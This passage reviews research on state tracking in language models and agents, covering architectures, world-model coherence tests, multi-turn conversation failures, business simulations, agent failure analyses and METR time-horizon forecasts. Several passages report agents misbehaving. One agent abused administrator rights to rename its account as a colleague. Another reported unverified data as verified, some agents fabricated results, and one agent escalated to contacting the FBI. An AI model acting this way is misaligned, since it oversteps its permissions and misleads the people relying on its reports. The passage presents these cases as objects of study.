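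If better state tracking caused these gains, they should be largest in code. After the first stage of training, however, the hybrid was 2.5 points worse than Olmo 3 on code. After further training it was about one point better, but it was level or slightly behind on LBPP, a set of coding problems that the developers had not used while building Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a more expressive network should learn more efficiently in general, even on tasks that don't involve state tracking. That would explain the gain on MMLU, but it also means the gain is not evidence of a better world model.

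On StateBench, the pretrained hybrid stayed at chance on even the shortest general finite problems, although a model one twenty-fifth its size learned them when trained on them directly. The architecture can evidently support the skill, so ordinary pretraining probably rewards it too little for the model to learn it. To add the skill after pretraining, *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) inserts up to four state-tracking layers into existing hybrids of up to 30 billion parameters and trains only those layers, on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. The training examples have up to six moves, and the tests have up to 26.

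### From better scores to better agents

These experiments measure text prediction, knowledge, recall and synthetic tracking, so they don't show whether a recurrent state makes an agent more reliable. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* calls state tracking particularly important for agents that work with an interface, but its experiments did not include any. It suggests that learning robotics or learning to control graphical interfaces end to end could be even harder for transformers than its simple tasks. Siems and colleagues describe the gains from state-tracking architectures on real-world tasks as modest so far.

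Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a good pair for a direct test because they share most of their design and training data, and Merrill and colleagues have applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. Both models could work in the same harness on jobs whose commands print nothing when they succeed. In one condition, the agents could list the current state at any time, and in the other they would have only the history. A benefit from recurrence should appear mainly in the second condition, and only after training that teaches the hybrid to use its recurrent layers to track state. If the hybrid also did better when it could list the state, the cause would more likely be something else, such as its better recall from long inputs.

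## Coherence failures in working agents

An agent with a coherent world model treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state. If servers 1 and 2 swap services twice, it should act as if neither swap had happened. It should also distinguish histories that lead to different states, even when the same next command would work after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns these two requirements into a test that needs only a model's outputs.

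### Valid turns on an impossible map

Researchers had often judged how well a model understood a game by the share of its moves that were legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show that a program can score well on this measure without tracking the board. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

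The new test extends further ahead, to the shortest continuations that are valid after one history but not after another. When both histories lead to the same state, no such continuations exist, and the compression score is the share of these cases in which the model also finds none. When the states differ, distinction recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model identifies. The random Connect Four player has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every history.

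Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next compass direction in taxi routes across Manhattan, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Each training set contained either shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered distances, or random walks. The researchers then replaced some of the models' turns with other valid turns, as a road closure might. The last three columns show how often the models still produced a valid route when each turn had a 0%, 1% or 10% chance of a random detour.

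| Training routes | Next turn valid | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but adding a 1% chance of a detour at each turn caused almost a third of its routes to fail. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour, so a single unexpected turn seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that had one.

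Even the random-walk model had an incoherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, some streets ran in physically impossible directions and others needed flyovers above neighbouring streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

The depth limit probably does not explain these failures. A linear readout of the last layer gave the right current intersection in more than 90% of cases for all three models, so the networks mostly encoded the current position. The models in the second and third rows also had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but different training data. Training on random walks, which were more varied and about three times as numerous, raised distinction recall from 24% to 100%. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model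 trained on synthetic games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did badly. An agent that has learned mostly from successful runs may have the same weakness, because it has seen few of the states that follow a mistake.

General language models also scored poorly. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but its compression score was only 21%. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating orders. Three people can sit in only six orders, so the size of the puzzle can't explain the failure.

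A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the underlying state when they learn a new task. The researchers fine-tuned each model repeatedly on small datasets in which the label depended only on the state, then checked whether it gave the same label to new histories that led to the same state. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For a walker moving along a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48, Mamba 0.57 and a recurrent LSTM 0.78. All three had made only legal moves before fine-tuning.

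The walker's position is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, which a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute. The transformer's low score therefore reflects what it learned rather than a limit on what it can express, so it is not evidence that the task requires recurrence. On Othello, the transformer was not consistently worse than the other models. All the models tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

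The same study also tested whether models learn how things change. A transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but after it was fine-tuned to predict the forces on them, its outputs implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, part of the state is what the user wants, and users often reveal this gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects models by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One of the instructions was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the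 melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and each model attempted each instruction ten times. A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had revealed every piece of the instruction, so a model could answer more than once in a conversation. In a control condition, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

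Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. Every model got worse on every task, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. When models received the pieces together in a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording had done little harm.

Laban and colleagues separate ability from reliability by comparing a model's ten attempts at each instruction. A model's 90th-percentile score, which is close to its best, fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but they did so much less consistently.

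Mozer and colleagues attribute these results to failures in state tracking, which is fair in the broad sense that the models lost track of what the user wanted. But each piece of the instruction only adds a requirement, so the model can retrieve them all without composing a chain of updates. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. If a shortage of layers were the cause, the models should also have struggled when they received the same pieces as a list.

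Failed retrieval doesn't fully explain the results either. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% with the list and 59% in conversation. When the user repeated all earlier pieces in every message, it scored 65%. When the user restated everything in one extra message at the end, it scored 77%, still 14 points below the list score. That final message contained every requirement, so something in the earlier conversation must have interfered.

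Laban and colleagues suspect that the models' own replies cause the failures. Models tended to propose complete solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on those attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion on newer models. Scores fell by between 14 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 22 points (Qwen3-14B), although a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply may have restricted how much the models could reason. The researchers then replayed the users' messages with every earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

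This raised the average score by only 2.7 points, but the average hides large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 on code, where earlier drafts presumably contained useful work. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of failures but caused 15% of successes to fail. Repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original made no difference, so the benefit did not come from shortening the context.

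Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though with about six attempts per conversation, some of these improvements are probably luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, 43 had the same kind of effect each time.

A model's own words can evidently mislead it, much as in the running-sum experiments on self-conditioning, but they explain only part of the loss. Other work points to training and to the interaction itself. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to maintain a short rolling memory as information arrived. These models did better than ones that relied on the full history, even when the memory-trained models were also given the full history at test time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026),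 in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, rather than a lack of capability. Better search doesn't remove the decline, which *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found in question answering with every retrieval method it tested.

### Hidden numbers and secret words

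In the hidden-number game, Gemini 3 answered "lower" to 41 and later "higher" to 70. Mozer and colleagues point out that the model does not need to have a number in mind to play. To stay consistent, it only has to track the range its answers have left open. Each new answer can only tighten one end of that range, which makes this far easier than tracking swaps.

Other games do require a secret. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model cannot reliably keep one if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the model is hosting a game of hangman, the board shows C_T, and the player guesses A. The right reply depends on whether the model chose CAT or COT, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model must give each possible reply with the same probability whichever word it chose.

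This result does not depend on depth, so it would apply even to a network with unlimited layers. It would also apply to a recurrent network that starts each turn with an empty state. The one way around it is for the model to derive the same word from the opening message at every turn. That would keep it consistent, but it would not be choosing freely among words.

Reasoning models can choose a word in their reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues found this problem in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test it systematically, they stopped games partway and continued each in several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether its word was some other word that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest.

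Ordinary chat models failed this test regardless of size, as did memory systems that retrieve facts from earlier in the conversation. The model became consistent again when it had a private working memory that it updated each turn and that the software put back in the prompt. The same remedy worked when the model played a patient for a medical student to diagnose. Without it, the patient's illness could change during the interview. An agent can lose a decision in the same way if its harness drops the reasoning in which the model made it, but an agent with access to files can write the decision down.

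### A game with the board in view

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with agents that work from an explicit state. Its game, Flux, starts with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Players take turns to double a number or halve it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number remains. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has won after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain. Otherwise, the Amplifier wins.

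The explicit-state agents won 79% of games, the language models won 11%, and invalid moves accounted for the remaining 10%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the language models' lack of a persistent, updated state. They present the experiment as an illustration, not as proof of a general advantage.

The comparison can't isolate state tracking, because the language models also saw the current board on every turn. The agents that beat them had trained for 30,000 games, whereas the language models had only a description of the rules. The language models were also older ones (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

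The paper's baseline games suggest that the choice of moves mattered more. As Amplifiers, the language models won 10–16% of games against the trained Shrinker, hardly more than the 10.5% won by random moves. A simple rule that looked one move ahead beat the same Shrinker every time. It used only the current board, which the language models could also see, so they didn't need a better memory to win. As Shrinkers, they won 6–14% of games against the trained Amplifier. The trained Shrinker never beat that Amplifier, so access to an explicit state was not enough to win.

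Some of the language models' mistakes look like failures to track state. The models sometimes chose positions in the row that no longer existed, perhaps because the conversation still contained earlier boards. Other mistakes were probably not tracking errors. For example, a model would double a large number when the total was already close to 20, even though it could have calculated the total from the numbers it was shown.

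How a harness presents the state also affects how well a model plays. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same information in different forms in games such as the Tower of Hanoi. Plain language worked most reliably across models, and a running summary of at most 25 tokens often worked better than the full history. Asking models to draw a text map also helped, mainly because drawing it made them work through the layout. Even with better presentation, the models remained unreliable on long tasks that combined several subtasks.

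### Running a simulated business

Business simulations come closer to an agent's real work, because a decision about stock or prices can matter weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a vending machine with $500 in starting capital and a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered products by e-mail, set prices and directed a helper that restocked the machine. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save and look up notes.

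Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. Its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. Every model had runs that went off course, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed its orders had arrived when they had not yet, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It wrongly concluded that the business was about to collapse and declared it closed, believing this would stop the daily fee. When the fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The first mistake was about the current state, and checking the inventory would have corrected it. In expecting the closure to stop the fee, the agent was wrong about the effects of its actions.

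Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when agents failed and when their context filled up, so limited memory is not an obvious cause. A long chain of updates is not an obvious cause either, because the agent can look up its stock and cash in the simulator and rarely has to work them out from past transactions. In its best run, Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read any of them back.

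Newer simulations extend this approach. *AutoVend* (2026) covers operations at several sites and describes other simulations of a supermarket, online shops and, in Vending-Bench 2, a year of running a vending machine. It notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A low balance could come from a forgotten delivery or from poor pricing based on accurate records.

### Where errors enter

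Researchers have to read an agent's runs to find out why they failed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on tasks that involved finding information and answering a question. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the failure.

These errors came early, typically 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, agents kept and reused the faulty information. Wang and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found a similar pattern, where the first error usually came early and the symptoms appeared much later.

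In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those 68. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

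Problems were flagged in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the faulty information. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the problem, so they soon ran into it again. In 35 runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

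Wang and colleagues describe another run, in a simulated software company, that combined several of these errors. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer.

Some failures were not an agent's fault. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators originally blamed another agent in most cases.

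### Sorting the failures by cause

The table groups the failures by five possible causes and gives the nearest category from Wang and colleagues' study for each. The matches are approximate because that study did not classify failures by these causes.

| Cause | Example | Nearest category | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscomposed updates | Applying swaps of services in the wrong order | None | – |
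| Missed retrieval | Overlooking a requirement from the middle of a conversation | An observation that an agent misread or dropped | 10 |
| Out-of-date observation | Choosing a position that has disappeared from the Flux board | None | – |
| Wrong action | Doubling a number when the visible total is close to 20 | A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Lost goal or instruction | Passing on a garbled version of the task | A faulty handoff or task description | 12 |

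The remaining 33 runs fit none of the five causes. In 25 of them, an agent made up a fact or result, or passed a placeholder to a tool as if it were real. Faults in tools or the environment account for the other eight.

The number of failures that involve state tracking depends on how it is defined. In 71 runs, the error first affected the agent's information about the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed. If any false belief about the current situation counts, most of the failures qualify. If state tracking means computing the state from a sequence of updates, the closest category is the ten misread or dropped observations, though each may have involved only one observation.

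None of the 95 failures can be tied to the limit on a single forward pass. The agents wrote text between steps, which lets a model get past that limit, and most of the runs were short, with median lengths of 33 and 9 steps in the two main groups. The tasks also rarely changed anything, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. A study of question answering would find few errors in composing updates even if agents were bad at it. LEAPS's code-tracking task supplies long series of edits, but the model only reads them and does not act as an agent.

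The labels could also hide such failures. If an agent had every swap in its context and still restarted the wrong server, the annotator might label the error a misread observation or a wrong decision despite adequate information. The annotator's judgements are also uncertain. In 59% of the runs with human labels, the origin it chose was within one step of the human-labelled decisive step. Some disagreement is expected because the two labels have different definitions, but Wang and colleagues had no second set of human annotations to check against.

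Li and colleagues' method of editing a history and replaying it could test these causes more directly. A researcher could insert the correct current state just before an agent's first error, then rerun the agent several times with and without the edit. If the agent succeeded more often with the edit, a wrong or missing state would be a likely cause. If it still made the same mistake, the problem would more likely be its choice of action.

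## What state tracking implies for forecasts of agent capability

If the limit on a single forward pass held back long-horizon agents in general, their progress should slow as tasks get longer. The most widely used measure of this progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

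### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks behind METR's time-horizon estimates up to May 2026. Typically about four software engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

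Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption, because the formula doesn't use the models' release dates.

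The formula also leaves out how long the model takes and how many state changes it has to track. An hour of human work might involve one overwritten setting or a thousand swaps, so a horizon of 27 hours can't be converted into a number of state changes.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, and we can't tell from the public data whether it did.

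Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI models. Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than increasing it tenfold again to 5 hours. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length beyond the current range of about 30 hours, so a state-tracking barrier could exist at longer horizons without having affected results so far.

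### Forecasts of the trend

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

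The January forecast looked out of date within weeks, yet it is closer than the revision to METR's November figure of 27 hours. This doesn't refute the revision, because the revision was about tasks like those in the old set and the November figure comes from harder ones. It does show that forecasters can learn little from a single release. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks in the old set were long enough to challenge the model.

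Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues found in November. Growth had not slowed by then, though the forecast period extends through 2027.

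### Work that no program can score

In METR's tests, models did less well on tasks that require judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check success quickly, which is harder for a choice of research direction than for a piece of code. Epoch AI, a research institute, cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

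AI also looks less impressive in tests on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. One extrapolation puts the horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

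Comparing the same models narrows the gap to factors of 33 and 41. The comparison still depends on converting a general capability index into hours, and some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to office work.

Hidden state may explain part of the gap. An employee knows things about a project that aren't in any file, such as what a colleague meant or why the team abandoned an earlier plan. METR's original tasks involved no other agents, and a program could score all of them. But real work also has vaguer goals and slower feedback, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from losing track of state.

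### What a 50% horizon leaves open

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for this drop. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. The survival of an agent's attempt then follows the same law as radioactive decay. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

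p(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

If errors are independent, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through both halves. This is the horizon-length formula with task length measured in human time instead of steps.

Solving for the length at which success falls to a chosen level q gives

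T_q = T × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

By the formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes.

Ord noticed that people don't follow this pattern. The engineers in METR's data succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant rate of failure, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the figures combine people of different ability, which would produce a similar curve.

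### A hazard that declines

The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is called the hazard. Gus Hamilton tested whether it stays constant by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

p(t) = 0.5^((t/T)ᵏ)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model, and if k is less than 1, the hazard declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was significantly below 1 for every model. For people, it was 0.37. These results convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that his original model was probably wrong.

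The table shows what each value implies for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Length for 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A declining hazard improves the outlook for long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. With k = 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes under a constant hazard. The last row also shows the danger of extending such curves far beyond the data, since nobody has measured tasks that take a person 0.04 seconds.

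Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's curve and found that METR's fits slightly better. The two agree fairly well near the 50% point, but METR's curve puts the 99% horizon twenty times higher. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data, and he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

More data of the same kind would not easily settle this. If 2% of the tasks in a test are faulty, a perfect agent scores 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. Even with flawless tasks, an agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. If those were separate tasks of 27 hours each, they would represent more than 8,000 hours of skilled work.

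### What the hazard says about state tracking

If errors in an agent's picture of the current state accumulate, its hazard should rise during a task. An agent that is wrong about which server a service runs on is more likely to restart the wrong server later, and self-conditioning would add further mistakes. Hamilton's result seems to contradict this, but when easy and hard tasks are pooled, the measured hazard can fall even if it is constant or rising on each task.

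Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every half-hour on one half of the tasks and every four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 55% at one hour, 38% at two and 25% at four. If the average hazard stayed constant at the rate that gives 55% at one hour, success would be 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The hazard is constant on each task, but the average declines because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy ones.

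Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that tasks do differ in this way. If attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. So at its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others.

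This is evidence against occasional slips, such as miscopying a command, being the main cause of failure, since slips would make only some attempts fail. It doesn't rule out state tracking altogether, because a model could fail every attempt at a task with thousands of hidden swaps. The results are also less uniform on the longest tasks. Of 19 tasks in the old set that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably, according to Cotra.

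### The case for recurrence

Mozer and colleagues expect that models will need to carry an internal state from step to step to stay coherent over long periods. They can also explain why transformers have managed so well without one. A transformer can look up earlier input, and it can represent parts of a state separately, which lets it update the locations of two people independently, but neither method handles swaps well, such as when the two people trade places.

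On this account, agents should do well on most work and fail where the parts of a state interact and the environment doesn't show the result. The growth in time horizons is compatible with that, but it contradicts the stronger claim that agents can't get much beyond short tasks until their models have internal recurrence. Written reasoning already carries the state forward, as Mozer and colleagues accept. Their main objection is that it wastes computation and fills the context window. A time horizon can't test this objection because it doesn't count the model's time and costs.

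Advocates of explicit world models, such as Alaswad and colleagues, want agents to keep a separate state and a model of how actions change it. The best argument for this is that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent world model, as the taxi routes in Manhattan showed. People and software can also inspect and correct an explicit state. But coding agents already have much of what this approach offers, since the repository holds the state and running the code shows the effect of a change. Progress on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence about agents that must predict the effects of their actions without trying them.

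### The case for more sequential computation

Sinha and colleagues expect larger models and longer written reasoning to keep increasing the length of tasks that models can complete. Their central argument is that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in task length.

The growth since March 2025 illustrates the point. If an agent takes one step per minute of human time and errors are independent, a one-hour horizon requires 98.9% accuracy per step and a 27-hour horizon requires 99.96%. Improving accuracy by about one percentage point therefore makes the horizon 27 times longer.

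Some evidence also suggests that models have become better at using written reasoning, separately from becoming better at predicting text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes a research note that METR published on 5 December. From early 2026, OpenAI's models improved at predicting a fixed set of code at four to ten times the earlier rate, but general measures of capability showed no matching jump. METR suggests that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when text prediction hardly changes. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in prediction.

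METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the extra tokens could help with planning or checking as much as with tracking state. Still, this explanation fits the trend more directly than the other positions considered here. Its main weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. If models fail certain tasks on every attempt, more accurate steps will help only when those failures come from accumulated errors, not when the model lacks a method or information.

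### The case for tools and records

An agent that can look up the state, or keep a good record of it, may never have to combine many updates in its activations. Cotra gives a reason this could get easier as projects get longer. In a one-hour task such as debugging a failing test, the right next step depends on everything that came before and on the exact state of the code, so it makes little sense to divide the work among several people. A month of work is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller ones.

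If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and all would keep records good enough that no agent needed to track the state of the whole project. Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on large projects benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their written records don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without it might take two months. But agents have far more patience than people for keeping records.

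The trend supports this position for tasks like METR's, where agents work with tools and files hold most of the state. It is not evidence that tools solve the problem everywhere.

According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The finding also covers AI research as a whole, so a weakness confined to tracking hidden, interacting states could easily go unnoticed.

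### A conditional forecast

Whether the state-tracking limit constrains an agent depends mainly on the kind of update, whether the agent can read the true state, and how reliable the agent must be. In the table, "hidden" means the agent has seen the updates but can't query the resulting state. "Exchanged" means updates that require the hardest level of state tracking, such as swaps among five or more items.

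| Update | True state | Required success | Does the limit bind? | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | Readable | 50% | No | Better models and longer reasoning |
| Overwritten | Readable | 99% | No, but old observations cause failures | Checking and acting in one command |
| Overwritten | Hidden | 50% | No, the latest write is enough | Better retrieval |
| Overwritten | Hidden | 99% | No, but missed or misread updates cause failures | A record that a program keeps |
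| Exchanged | Readable | 50% | No | Querying the state |
| Exchanged | Readable | 99% | Only if the agent acts without looking | A query just before each risky action |
| Exchanged | Hidden | 50% | Yes, if the agent combines a long series in one pass | Writing down the state after each update |
| Exchanged | Hidden | 99% | Yes in one pass, and written reasoning may still be too unreliable | A program that applies the updates, or a recurrent model that corrects its own errors |

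In the first six rows, the forecast is that horizons will keep growing and the limit will not slow them. Other things could, such as a lack of tasks with quick feedback or the rising cost of reinforcement learning.

The last two rows differ because an error in a swap persists. To have a 50% chance of following 1,000 hidden swaps correctly, an agent can make about one mistake per 1,400 updates. For a 99% chance, it can make only one per 99,500. Lee found leading models that followed 1,000 room swaps without an error, so written reasoning can already reach the 50% level. Reaching the 99% level would require roughly 70 times fewer errors, but a short program would achieve it immediately if the agent can give it the updates correctly.

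None of these remedies helps if the agent never saw an update. It then has to ask, or choose an action that is safe under every possibility.

The required reliability also determines whether the limit would show up in a measure like METR's. If 5% of tasks depend on hidden exchanges and an agent fails all of them, it needs a success rate of 52.6% on the rest to succeed at half of all tasks. With a constant hazard, this shortens its 50% horizon by about 7%, much less than the uncertainty in the measurement. But its overall success rate can't exceed 95%, so it has no 99% horizon at any length. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling for years while the limit excluded agents from work that requires near-perfect reliability. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has counted how often agents' work depends on hidden exchanges.

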